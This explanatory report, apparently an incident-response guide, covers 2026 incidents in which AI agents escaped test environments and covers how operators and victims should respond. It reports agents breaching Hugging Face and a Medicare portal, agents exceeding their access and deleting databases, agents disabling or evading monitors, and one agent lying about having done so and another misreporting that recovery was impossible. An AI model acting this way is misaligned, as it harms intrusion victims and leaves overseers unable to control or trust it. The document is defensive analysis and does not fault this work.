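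The attack ran from July 11 to July 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. On July 20, nine days after the attack began and four days after the disclosure, OpenAI discovered that its own agents had probably carried it out, and moved to contain them (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI, August 2026).

On August 26, the evaluation group METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. A repair that only closes the flaw would therefore leave in place whatever made the scorer worth attacking.

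### Limits on access

Practice 1 is mostly ordinary security applied to agents. NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators to give an agent only the access its task requires and to let it contact only approved addresses, through a gateway that someone monitors. Where possible, operators should use new machines for each run and destroy them afterwards, so that one agent can't leave anything for the next. Agents should communicate with each other only through intended channels. Operators should also look for ways an agent could keep working after they think they have stopped it, especially by copying the model's weights or running the model somewhere unmonitored.

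The agencies depart from ordinary practice by telling operators to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently. A security team normally ranks a flaw partly by how likely anyone is to discover it, and may leave an obscure one for later, which is unwise when there are many agents. If each of 1,200 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a flaw, and they search independently, the chance that at least one finds it is about 70%. If the agents can also message each other, all of them can then use it.

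Security experts disagree about what the Hugging Face incident shows about isolated test environments, or sandboxes. In TechTarget's *What CISOs should take from the Hugging Face-OpenAI incident*, Rich Mogull of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says the incident doesn't discredit them, because this sandbox had a hole and the system appears to have been unmonitored. The consultant Jen Waltz says the sandbox itself worked but its surroundings failed. Both conclude that operators should apply established controls properly. But operators can't patch an unknown flaw, so they also need a second barrier and a monitor that detects when an agent has got past the first.

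The agencies also want written instructions that state the task's scope and limits. Investigators need this record to determine whether an agent acted outside its instructions. The instructions also have to be accurate. In the breaches that Anthropic disclosed in July, the operator had told the models that they had no internet access when they did.

Operators should have people and AI systems attack these controls before using them. The agencies would let AI systems do this only where an agent that went beyond the exercise couldn't harm critical systems, since it could otherwise cause the kind of incident the controls are meant to prevent.

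### Staff readiness

Under practice 2, an operator sets criteria for recognising and scoring control incidents, runs drills, brings in outside auditors and gives outsiders a way to report that an agent has reached them. Senior leaders should approve the risk before a training run or evaluation starts. One assessment can cover several runs, according to the National Law Review.

A laboratory that thinks of its tests as internal can easily neglect its channel for outside reports. In the Hugging Face incident, the victim announced the attack before the operator knew that its agents were responsible. A useful channel needs someone on duty who can compare the times and network addresses in a report with everything the laboratory was running that day. The laboratory can test this with a drill in which a colleague reports a fictional intrusion and the team measures how long it takes to identify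 the run and stop it.

NIST, NSA and CISA say that severity may determine which practices apply, but they leave severity scores for future work. An operator therefore needs its own severity scale, like the one sketched for triage, before it can follow the advice on pausing similar agents.

### Monitoring

Monitoring starts with written limits on what each agent may do. Practice 3 then covers four layers: the model's reasoning and output, the harness that runs its tools, the host machine, and the network.

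Suppose an agent that should be testing a practice website contacts a real one. The network log shows the address, and the harness log shows which tool call sent the request. The host log shows whether the agent also started a program that could keep sending requests by itself. The model's reasoning may show whether it mistook the real site for the practice one. If the network log shows an action that is missing from the harness log, someone or something has bypassed the harness, which alone is reason to stop the run.

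The agencies also recommend canaries, which are decoys placed where no legitimate task would lead, such as a fake password outside the test environment. An alert from a canary therefore deserves immediate attention. However, an agent can escape without ever coming across one. The Cloud Security Alliance also recommends decoys in its review of the Hugging Face incident, according to TechTarget.

### Protection of the monitors

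Practice 4 treats the agent as a possible threat to the systems that monitor it. Agents should have no access to monitors or logs, and operators should attack their own monitors to find weaknesses. National Law Review adds that operators should assume any output they monitor might contain an exploit. Many monitors are models that read the agent's text, so that text could mislead them just as a prompt injection misleads an assistant.

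The agencies prefer several monitoring models from different families, according to Clubic. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of bad actions. If their misses are unrelated, only 1% of bad actions will get past both. If the monitors come from the same family and share a blind spot that covers 8% of bad actions, about 8% will get past both, so adding the second monitor will help very little.

OpenAI disclosed in October that two of its agents had weakened systems for detecting AI misbehaviour while doing ordinary engineering work, and that one of them denied it when its user asked. Neither run stopped automatically. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that neither episode received OpenAI's highest severity rating, the only one that alerts its security team immediately.

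A scale based on damage would probably rate such episodes low, because nothing had yet gone wrong outside the company. But once a monitor stops working, the operator no longer knows whether anything has gone wrong. According to The Vanguard USA, the agencies address this with shutdown policies that cover monitor outages and tampering as well as unintended activity. Under such a policy, a run stops when its monitor stops working, whatever explanation the agent gives.

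OpenAI had also seen several cases in which a monitored agent launched a new deployment without monitoring. The company has specifically instructed its automatic reviewer, which checks all internal use of its coding agent, to block attempts to disable monitoring. This is a modest fix, since Help Net Security reports that the reviewer was already supposed to block attempts to get around security measures. OpenAI also has a stronger plan to require a documented safety case for the monitoring of every category of workload, and to automatically terminate any workload that doesn't meet this requirement.

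### Evidence

In an ordinary intrusion, investigators copy logs, disks and memory. Practice 5 also calls for preserving the model. The list of things to preserve in National Law Review includes weights, intermediate checkpoints, test environments and network logs, as far as the investigation requires them.

The Coalition for Secure AI already included weights in its list of what to copy, but the need to copy them is greater during training. Developers can usually retrieve a released model later because it stays the same, but each training update changes the model, so the version that misbehaved may no longer exist a day later.

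OpenAI wants to know whether the agents in its October incidents failed to understand why monitoring matters or have a tendency to evade it. It plans to restart them from the same point many times to see how often they make the same choice, compare their behaviour in paired tests, and examine the models' internal activity. All of this requires the models' weights, because transcripts alone are not enough. OpenAI says that it has no satisfying explanation yet, even though it has the models.

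Storing checkpoints costs little compared with training. A model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes at two bytes per weight. Hourly checkpoints over two weeks would take up 672 terabytes, which would cost about $13,400 a month at two cents per gigabyte. Security is a bigger concern, because every checkpoint is another copy that could be stolen, and some may predate the model's safety training. The operator should keep the checkpoints from around the incident under strict access controls and delete the rest on schedule.

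The agencies also want operators to keep records of actions and tool calls that an agent attempted but a control blocked. Suppose an agent tries 40 times in three hours to reach a forbidden server and succeeds on the 41st attempt. If the log contains only completed actions, the team sees one event and may conclude that the trouble began then. If it also contains the blocked attempts, the team can see that the trouble began three hours earlier and that nobody responded to 40 warnings. The team can also search other agents' records to find which of them tried and failed to reach the same server.

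### Cross-checks and similar agents

These incidents are too large to investigate without some use of AI. At one minute each, the 70,000 messages and files at OpenAI would take a person about 29 working weeks to read. According to National Law Review, the agencies want people to verify the key facts and want models from outside the agent's family to cross-check the findings.

An investigating model from the same family as the agent may have learned the same habits, and so may not flag the agent's conduct as unusual. In one of OpenAI's October cases, an agent and its subagent both interpreted a loosely worded instruction as permission to drop the monitor. An investigating model with similar training could interpret it the same way.

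The cross-check is independent only if the second model is given the raw logs rather than the first model's summary. People should then read the logs wherever the two models disagree, and a random sample of the cases where they agree, because both may be wrong. A laboratory that doesn't want to send confidential logs to a competitor can run an open-weight model on an isolated machine.

OpenAI went further by letting METR investigate. METR's account of the agents' messages and reasoning suggests that OpenAI had preserved both, which is much of what practice 5 requires. An outside investigator also has less reason than the company to prefer a convenient explanation.

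Investigators also have to examine similar agents, both for involvement in the incident and for similar failures of control. At OpenAI, roughly 500 agents didn't join the attack, but some may have passed on messages that helped the 700 that did. Pausing only the attackers would have left the others running with access to the same board. A separate search for similar failures would cover agents that had never used the board but ran in environments with the same flaw.

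Similar agents may even belong to different companies. Irregular, a firm that runs evaluations for AI laboratories, found that its customers' disclosures all resulted from the same issue in one evaluation scenario, according to SC Media. OpenAI and Anthropic were both affected. The similar agents were therefore all those that ran that scenario, whichever laboratory's model they used, and only Irregular could identify them all.

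### Shutdown

The first step in Practice 6 is to shut down the affected trajectories automatically. A trajectory is one agent's sequence of steps in one attempt at a task. People are too slow to do this by hand. If each agent acts every ten seconds and the engineer on call takes 15 minutes to respond, one agent will have taken 90 actions by then, and 700 agents will have taken 63,000.

False alarms do little harm in laboratory evaluations. If automatic shutdown wrongly stopped one run in 1,000, a laboratory with 141,000 evaluation runs would have to repeat 141 of them. Interrupting an agent in a hospital or warehouse is riskier, because a half-finished task may do damage. This is one reason not to copy the laboratory practices unchanged into a deployed service.

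Once the agents have stopped, the operator pauses similar agents if the incident is severe enough, revokes the credentials the stopped agents accessed and rebuilds the environments they compromised. It also looks for ways the agents could get back in, such as backdoors in code and hidden communication channels. TechRadar notes that the agencies tell laboratories to revoke the credentials under their own control, so outside organisations have to revoke any credentials stolen from them.

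OpenAI stopped much more than the agents involved. On August 18 it announced that it had put reinforcement learning meant for deployment on a two-week pause, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Pausing training makes sense because its researchers attributed the break-in to behaviour that training had rewarded. If the infrastructure flaw had been the only cause, stopping the evaluations would have been enough.

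### Verified restart

Before restarting, the operator rebuilds the system from weights, harness code, container images and tool settings that it has verified. It then tests the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanism, and records who accepted the remaining risk. Practice 7 also includes a test missing from ordinary playbooks, in which the operator checks that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's trajectory.

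The team can test the new controls in two ways. It can replay the recorded actions one by one in a sealed copy of the system with the controls switched on, and note where the first alert or block occurs. Or it can let the agent attempt the task again. The second method is less reliable because the agent may act differently from one run to the next, whereas the recorded actions stay the same.

Rerunning an agent proves very little when the incident is rare. If an agent strays from its instructions once in 23,500 evaluations, the rate Lebanon24 reported for one laboratory, then by the rule of three it would take about 70,500 clean runs to show any improvement. In the British AI Security Institute's test, where agents went out of bounds in 10 of 122 runs, about 35 clean runs would show that the rate had fallen, and 300 would show that it was below 1%.

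If the new controls block the agent at step 12 of a replay, the recorded actions can't show what it would have tried next. To find out, the team can restore the saved model at that point, tell it that the action failed and let it continue in the sealed copy. The team should repeat this many times, since the agent may try something different each time.

OpenAI's experience in September suggests caution about restarting training after a hold. On September 20, 23 days after the company lifted its hold on the largest run, an agent in a training run got past a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other work in which its most capable models use tools. The incident doesn't prove that the August restart was careless, because the agent may have exploited an unrelated gap.

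The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Outsiders can't check that confidence. A laboratory that follows practice 7 would have a list of the controls it tested and the step at which each one caught the replayed incident, and outsiders could check both.

### Recovery that doesn't train the problem in

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and software scores each attempt and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If an agent breaks out of its environment and scores higher as a result, the next update may teach the model to do it again. Repairing the environment and resuming training from the latest checkpoint does not undo that update.

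The agencies therefore recommend "training-safe recovery", meaning that the repair should neither reinforce the behaviour nor make it harder to detect. National Law Review lists this under practice 7. Ordinary incident response has no equivalent, because repairing a server doesn't train it.

Penalising every attempt that a monitor flags during training can make violations harder to detect. Suppose 50 of 1,000 attempts break the rules and the monitor catches 40. The developer penalises those 40, but the other ten keep their high scores. After more training, the monitor flags only five violations and misses 30. Alerts have fallen by 88% but violations by only 30%, because the share of violations that the monitor catches has dropped from four in five to one in seven.

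In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) penalised a model for writing down its plans to cheat on coding tasks. With enough of this training, the model hid its intentions and kept cheating.

Leaving the flagged attempts out of training is gentler but doesn't fully solve the problem, since the attempts that the monitor missed still earn their scores. A safer recovery removes the reward itself:

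1. Stop updating the weights and save the current checkpoint as evidence.
2. Search the stored trajectories for the earliest attempt that gained from the behaviour.
3. Return to a checkpoint from before that attempt entered training.
4. Change the environment or the scoring so that the behaviour no longer pays.
5. Resume training, and measure the result with a detector whose verdicts play no part in the scores.

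As with poisoned data, the choice of checkpoint should depend more on when the harmful training began than on when someone noticed the harm. In the Hugging Face case, the rewarded attempts could have begun long before July 11. Going back that far also discards useful training, so a developer will be tempted to choose a later checkpoint. It should do so only if tests show that the later checkpoint doesn't have the habit, and like other tests, these can miss rare behaviour.

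No developer appears to have published a comparison of recovery procedures. The reasoning behind training-safe recovery is sound, but operators have little evidence about how much training they need to discard.

### How Anthropic found its breaches

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic reviewed records of more than 141,000 past cybersecurity evaluation runs and found three cases in which its models had reached real systems through third-party test environments, according to SC Media. Lebanon24's count of six incidents in 141,006 evaluations seems to come from the same review and may count individual runs. Anthropic disclosed the breaches on July 30. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports that the breaches dated back as far as April and that one model's malicious package had run on 15 systems.

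The review was possible only because Anthropic had kept the records, but it was too big to do by hand. At ten minutes per run, 141,000 runs would take 23,500 hours, or about 12 years of one person's working time. An automated search for traffic to addresses outside the test environment would narrow the runs to a manageable number, provided that someone had recorded the addresses.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI caught its agents in time. Anthropic found the breaches before two of the victims it was able to contact had noticed them, while OpenAI identified its role only after Hugging Face had gone public. Anthropic therefore handled discovery better, but its breaches went unnoticed for longer, up to about three months. Developers still need a monitor that can stop a run in progress, even if they search for breaches afterward.

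Anthropic halted its external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). Halting the evaluations dealt with the immediate cause, a test environment that mistakenly had internet access. The pause in training guarded against possible similar faults in other environments.

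A restart after this kind of error needs a simple check that doesn't involve the model. Before each run, a program inside the test environment tries to connect to an outside address, and the run starts only if the connection fails. In OpenAI's case with Irregular, the name of a fictional target also happened to match a real website. Evaluators can avoid this by using names that internet standards reserve for testing, such as those ending in ".test".

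Irregular fixed the scenario and notified the affected parties. It has since described work on documenting its setups, sharing forensic evidence and rechecking its environments. SC Media's commentator argues that customers should also have a contractual right to ask, months later, whether their runs used a configuration that turned out to be faulty. The evaluator can answer only if it recorded each run's version and settings and who approved them.

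In TechRadar, Mitiga's co-founder counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. His own tally from laboratory reports and other documents is more than 80 incidents, about half of which reached an outside party. He also describes a fabricated tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police on July 18, which went undetected for 72 days. A search for break-ins could easily miss such a message, because sending it requires no intrusion. Reviews of old runs should therefore also cover messages, purchases and published files.

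### What a deployer can do without the weights

Most organisations that use agents can't inspect or retrain the model. The case of PocketOS, a software company whose agent deleted its production database and backups during a routine task, shows how they can still respond. The agent had permission to run deletion commands, but the deletion fits the agencies' definition of a control incident because nobody had asked for it and it broke an implicit limit on the task.

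Each of the less familiar steps has a version that a deployer can carry out.

| Step | Laboratory with the weights | Deployer without them |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve the model | Save the weights and nearby checkpoints | Record the exact version label and ask the vendor to keep its logs |
| Keep refused actions | Save what the harness and gateway blocked | Save denied requests from the database, cloud and login services |
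| Check similar agents | Search runs with the same model, environment or scoring | Search agents with the same permissions, instructions or model version |
| Cross-check the findings | Give the trajectories to a model from another family | Have another vendor's model compare the transcript with the services' logs |
| Replay the incident | Run the recorded actions, then the saved model | Send the same commands to a copy of the system |
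| Change the behaviour | Repair the training | Change the permissions, the instructions or the model |

A company in this position should first revoke the credential that allowed the deletion, then save the agent's transcript and the database host's own log. TechRadar recommends relying on logs that the receiving system writes and the agent can't alter, and treating the agent's account of itself as a claim to be verified. Such accounts can be wrong. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that an agent from the coding platform Replit had deleted his production database during a freeze on changes and then told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore it.

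The company should therefore try every way of restoring the data, whatever the agent reports about it. It should work on a copy of what is left, because a failed attempt could overwrite data that a specialist might have recovered. Meanwhile, other staff can look for agents with the same deletion rights and suspend those rights, which usually won't stop the agents from doing their normal work.

The agent's new credential should let it read and change records but not delete a database. A person can hold a separate credential for deletions, and backups should be kept in an account that neither credential can access. The company then creates a test copy of the database, sends it the original deletion command using the agent's new credential, and checks that the database rejects it and that someone receives an alert. Mitiga's co-founder recommends this kind of replay even when the vendor says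 it has fixed the model.

The vendor may still be able to explain why the agent reacted to mismatched credentials by deleting data, so the deployer should send the vendor the transcript, the version label and the instructions the agent had at the time. In the meantime, the deployer can tell the agent to stop and ask whenever a login fails, but it shouldn't count on the agent obeying. If the vendor replaces the model, the deployer should repeat its tests, because a new version may handle the same obstacle differently.

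## Responding when another organisation's AI agent has entered your systems

Unlike a company whose own agent goes wrong, an organisation whose systems are entered by someone else's agent may not know that the intruder is an AI system or who operates it. Its logs show unfamiliar addresses, stolen credentials and many failed attempts, but these may not be enough to tell. The developer has the agent's instructions, reasoning and tool calls, but may not yet know that anything has happened.

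The victim's first steps are the same as for any intruder. The response differs later, in how much evidence there is, how much of it is misleading, and whom to ask for more.

### How Hugging Face defended itself

Hugging Face published its account on July 16, 2026, three days after the last agent action it later recovered. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder used a malicious dataset to run its own code in the company's data-processing software. From there it took over the underlying machine, collected cloud credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend.

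Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and it detected the intrusion by connecting several weak signals. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes the company's explanation that the successful path was hidden among thousands of failed ones. But the alerts didn't reach anyone quickly. SANS, which sells security training, reports on a readiness page based partly on the company's debrief for security leaders that the alerts had the wrong severity and nobody on call was paged that weekend. Hugging Face doesn't mention this in its statement, but its fixes include paging a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

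To contain the attack, Hugging Face closed the way in, removed the intruder from its clusters and revoked the affected credentials. It then began replacing other secrets as a precaution, hired outside forensic specialists, reported the attack to law enforcement and advised users to replace their access tokens.

It also rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean images, according to Rob T. Lee, who describes the case on SANS' website and co-wrote a post-mortem for the Cloud Security Alliance. The agents had left benchmark code everywhere, and responders couldn't tell it from real rootkits, tools that hide an intruder's presence. Rebuilding is better when it takes less time than working out what each file does, as long as the team first copies the compromised machines as evidence.

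Hugging Face later recovered roughly 17,600 actions by the OpenAI agent, which ran from July 9 to July 13, according to the technical report quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The agent averaged one action every 22 seconds for four and a half days. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse the log and says this took hours instead of days.

Most victims will not have the agent's logs. Hugging Face recovered some without the developer's help, from a code sandbox that the agent had used during the attack, and used them to reconstruct the agent's actions. Other victims should therefore ask any outside services that the intruder used to preserve their records.

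Hugging Face was also careful not to overclaim. It had verified that its container images and published packages were clean, but said only that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models and datasets. The second claim is weaker, because a gap in the logs could hide tampering. The company was still checking whether the intruder had reached customer data, and said it didn't know which model was behind the attack.

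OpenAI and Hugging Face were able to connect their investigations because both had kept track of credentials. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 16 to ask whether the breach had affected it. Four days later, OpenAI asked for help revoking some Hugging Face credentials it had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

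### When a commercial model refuses to help

The Deloitte consultants warn that a model may refuse to analyse attack material, as does SANS on its readiness page. Hugging Face said this happened when its responders first sent the attack log to leading commercial models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a responder from an attacker. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) also reports this.

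All these accounts describe one company's experience, and in its statement Hugging Face did not name the models or say what share of its requests they refused. The accounts show that a refusal can disrupt a real investigation, but not how often refusals occur. A backup is still worth having because it is cheap.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese laboratory Z.ai, and ran it on its own servers, which also kept the attack data and stolen credentials inside the company. SANS advises most organisations to rent computing capacity for such a model and to approve the contract before they need it. Renting is easier for a small team, but the logs then leave the organisation, so the team should first revoke any credentials in them.

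The team should also test the backup model, for example by giving it the logs from an old incident and comparing its timeline with the one the team's analysts produced. According to SANS, the Hugging Face team acknowledged that it hadn't checked its backup model for hidden behaviour.

### A procedure for the affected party

1. Declare an intrusion and close the way in.
2. Suspend automatic deletion of logs, and copy the records of logins, cloud services, databases and outgoing traffic.
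3. Revoke every identity and token that the intruder used or could have read.
4. Search for anything the intruder left behind.
5. Report the intrusion to the police and to the services that the intruder worked through.
6. Once the developer is known, ask it for timelines and transcripts.
7. Compare the developer's account with the organisation's own logs.

Step 3 is necessary even if the developer has already shut the agent down. Step 4 covers new accounts and app permissions. Mitiga's co-founder, in TechRadar, also recommends looking for changes to code repositories and for webhooks, which are automatic messages from one service to another. A webhook could keep sending data out after every stolen password has stopped working.

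A request to the developer should be specific enough for the victim to check the reply.

| What to request | What to compare it with |
|---|---|
| Start and end of each run, in a stated time zone | Login and network logs |
| Addresses and outside services that the agent used | Firewall and gateway logs |
| Credentials that the agent obtained | The list of revoked credentials |
| Full transcripts, including tool calls and their raw results | Database and file-access logs |
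| Files, accounts and packages that the agent created | The results of the search in step 4 |
| Other agents that had the same task or shared messages | Signs of earlier or later visits |
| Any of the victim's data that the developer still holds | Records of what left the network |

The developer may not answer quickly. The Legal 500's *Responding To AI-Driven Cyber Incidents* (2026) warns that the organisation behind the agent may face legal liability, and that prompts, model versions and messages between agents may become evidence. The victim should therefore first ask the developer in writing to preserve everything, then negotiate over copies.

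In the university triage example, an intruder copied a research database with a contractor's token. Suppose the laboratory's transcript shows 1,200 queries between 2 and 5 a.m., but the university's database log shows 1,450, the last 250 of them after 5 a.m. and from a different address. The transcript may be incomplete, a second agent may have used the token, or someone unrelated may also have stolen it. If the university accepted the laboratory's account, it would close the case without investigating those 250 queries.

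The developer's summary may just repeat what the agent claimed. Checking it against the university's log works only if the agent couldn't alter the log, so the log should be kept in an account where none of the compromised credentials can change it.

SANS also recommends planting decoy credentials, and reports that the Hugging Face team said it should have had some. SANS expects a fast, indiscriminate agent to trigger one within an hour. But Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, describing an agent that explored what it could do and was somewhat cautious. Decoys take few resources to set up and may well help, though SANS's one-hour estimate is a guess.

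### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent retrieved non-public statistics without the agency noticing, but OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. The table is based on documents submitted to parliament, as reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), with the 90-day mark added. Dates are in Australian time, so the access is listed as June 19, although it was June 18 in the United States.

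| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| June 19, 4 to 5 a.m. | The agent fails to get non-public data from another health agency, then breaks into the Medicare portal | 0 |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of past runs | 54 |
| September 10, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
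| September 11, 2:12 p.m. | Staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| September 15 | The agency confirms the flaw | 88 |
| September 17 | A log kept for 90 days would lose its record of the access | 90 |
| About September 19 | The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learn of the incident | 92 |
| October 6 | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologises at a parliamentary hearing | 109 |

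TechRadar counted 84 days from the American date of the access to the Australian date of the email. In a single time zone, the email came about 83 days after the access, but 84 days had passed by the time anyone at the agency read it.

With logs kept for 90 days, Services Australia would have had less than six days to save the evidence after reading the email, and two days after confirming the flaw. By the time instructions came from the Prime Minister's office, the evidence would have been gone. Suspending log deletion is therefore the first thing to do with any such notice, even before checking whether it is genuine.

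The email was easy to misread. OpenAI described a "security vulnerability", and the agency's staff began confirming that it existed, as they would with any bug report. But OpenAI was also reporting that its model had used the flaw to read program files and create a test file on the server. Whoever monitors an inbox like this should check at once whether a report describes a weakness or an intrusion, and pass on an intrusion immediately.

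Waiting also left the portal exposed to anyone else who found the flaw, because the agent had needed no account or password to get in. OpenAI knew of the incident for at least 29 days before it told the agency. A short notice on August 12, giving only the portal, the date and the method, would have let the agency close the flaw a month earlier, with 36 days left before a 90-day log expired.

Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that it had learned to inform victims even when it has only partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed the breach might never have come to light without the email. The company had also looked for a technical contact when it should have told ministers too. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*,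 Kwon said OpenAI had since told the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. This is a large improvement, but real-time monitoring had caught that hack. A breach found in old records may already be months old when the 48 hours begin.

Australian police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Telling ministers about an intrusion evidently doesn't count as reporting it to the police. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations from a review of the incident, but Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) notes that it didn't release the findings. Other agencies therefore can't use them to improve their own response.

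### How long a victim's logs need to last

Google took four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May, a delay that Mitiga's co-founder cites and that was longer than the Medicare one. A company that kept logs for only 90 days would have lost the evidence about a month before Google's confirmation. A developer can discover a breach, confirm it and tell the victim on three different dates, so the victim's logs have to cover the whole period from the breach to the notice.

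Some future notices will concern much older events. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI is reviewing agent tests going back to November 2025. If OpenAI discovered in October 2026 that a breach had occurred in November 2025, the victim would need logs about 11 months old. The US federal baseline of one year of retrievable logs would just cover this.

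### Whether the federal practices leave victims out

In a December 2026 article for TechRadar, Mitiga's co-founder objects that the October practices leave out victims. He points out that only a handful of laboratories build these models, while tens of thousands of companies use them.

The count of more than 80 incidents is his own, and his company sells incident response, but the figure may not be exaggerated. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one incident can affect several organisations, but the problem clearly extends well beyond the few victims named in the press.

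The practices offer victims some help. Under Practice 8, the developer should notify affected parties, which is what Services Australia most needed in August. NIST also plans to cover agentic systems in later phases of its work, and its general guidance in SP 800-61r3 already covers intrusions.

Even if the sender has a duty to notify, the victim still has to work out who should receive the notice, what to request from the developer and how to check the answer. The general guidance was written before this kind of case arose. Future work on deployed agents may not help much either, because Services Australia hadn't deployed the agent that broke into its systems.

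The same objection applies to some of the co-founder's own advice. About half of his ten recommendations concern agents that a company runs itself. For example, he recommends giving each agent its own credential and replaying an incident before switching the agent back on. His emphasis on identities fits the Hugging Face incident, where the agents stole credentials, but not the Medicare portal incident, where the agent used none. The agency in that case had to repair the server and check its files.

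His most useful suggestion for an organisation with no agents is to make itself easy for a laboratory to contact. It can publish a security contact that someone monitors at night and on weekends, with a telephone number for intrusions in progress. Organisations that buy AI services can also include notification terms in their contracts. The rest have no contract with the laboratory whose agent might enter their systems, so they depend on it choosing to notify them or being legally required to.

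## Who must be told, and by when

An organisation may never learn that an AI laboratory's agent entered its systems unless the laboratory tells it. Reporting laws do little to change this, because most require reports to a government office. Responders therefore have to work out separately which authorities they must tell by law and who else needs the information to protect themselves.

### Reporting, notifying and sharing

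The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, distinguished incident reporting from information sharing at NIST's May workshop. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) defines incident reporting as a formal notice to a designated authority that a qualifying incident has occurred. The notice usually goes one way, from company to regulator, within a fixed period. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society to prevent future incidents.

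The Forum lists affected parties under incident response, next to the company's internal teams, and has no separate category for notifying the people harmed. This makes sense because notifying victims is part of containment. A victim may have to revoke a token or close a flaw before the harm stops.

Each audience also needs different facts. If an insurer's AI assistant leaks claims records, the regulator needs the number of people affected and the probable cause. A customer needs to know which of her details leaked and what to do about it. Other insurers need to know how the attacker got in, but not the customers' names.

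### The laws side by side

Three of the rules below apply specifically to AI developers. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models explains how developers of the most capable models can meet a duty in Article 55 of the EU AI Act. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover developers of frontier models. Article 73 of the AI Act covers systems that the Act calls high-risk because they have sensitive uses, such as recruitment or access to essential services.

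The other three are general rules that often apply when AI is involved. The GDPR is the EU's data protection law, and NIS2 is its cybersecurity directive for important services such as energy and healthcare. CIRCIA is a US law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure.

In the third column, "attack" means that someone compromised a system's security, and "harm" means damage from what the AI system did, with or without an attacker.

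| Rule | Trigger | Attack or harm | Who reports to whom | Deadline after learning of it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | Harm, including harm that an attack causes | Provider to the national market surveillance authority, or sometimes the EU's AI Office | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |
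| EU code of practice | A serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | Both | Developer to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | August 2, 2025, for the duty behind it |
| California, SB 53 | A critical safety incident | Both, above a high threshold | Frontier developer to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | January 1, 2026 |
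| New York, RAISE Act | An incident under a definition modelled on California's | Both, above a high threshold | Large developer to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | January 1, 2027 |
| GDPR | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | Both | Organisation in charge of the data to the data protection authority, and to the people affected if the risk is high | 72 hours for the authority; without undue delay for the people | May 25, 2018 |
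| NIS2 | A significant incident at a covered organisation | Attack, or a failure that compromises data or services | Organisation to the national response team or authority | 24 hours for a warning; 72 for a notification; one month after that for a final report | October 18, 2024, through national laws |
| CIRCIA | A substantial cyber incident at a covered organisation | Attack | Organisation to CISA | 72 hours; 24 after paying a ransom | When CISA's final rule takes effect |

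CISA proposed its CIRCIA rule in April 2024 and later moved its target for the final version from October 2025 to May 2026. A US operator should check the rule's status in the Federal Register, since the final text also determines which organisations must report. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only for high-risk breaches, so a team should check whether that has become law.

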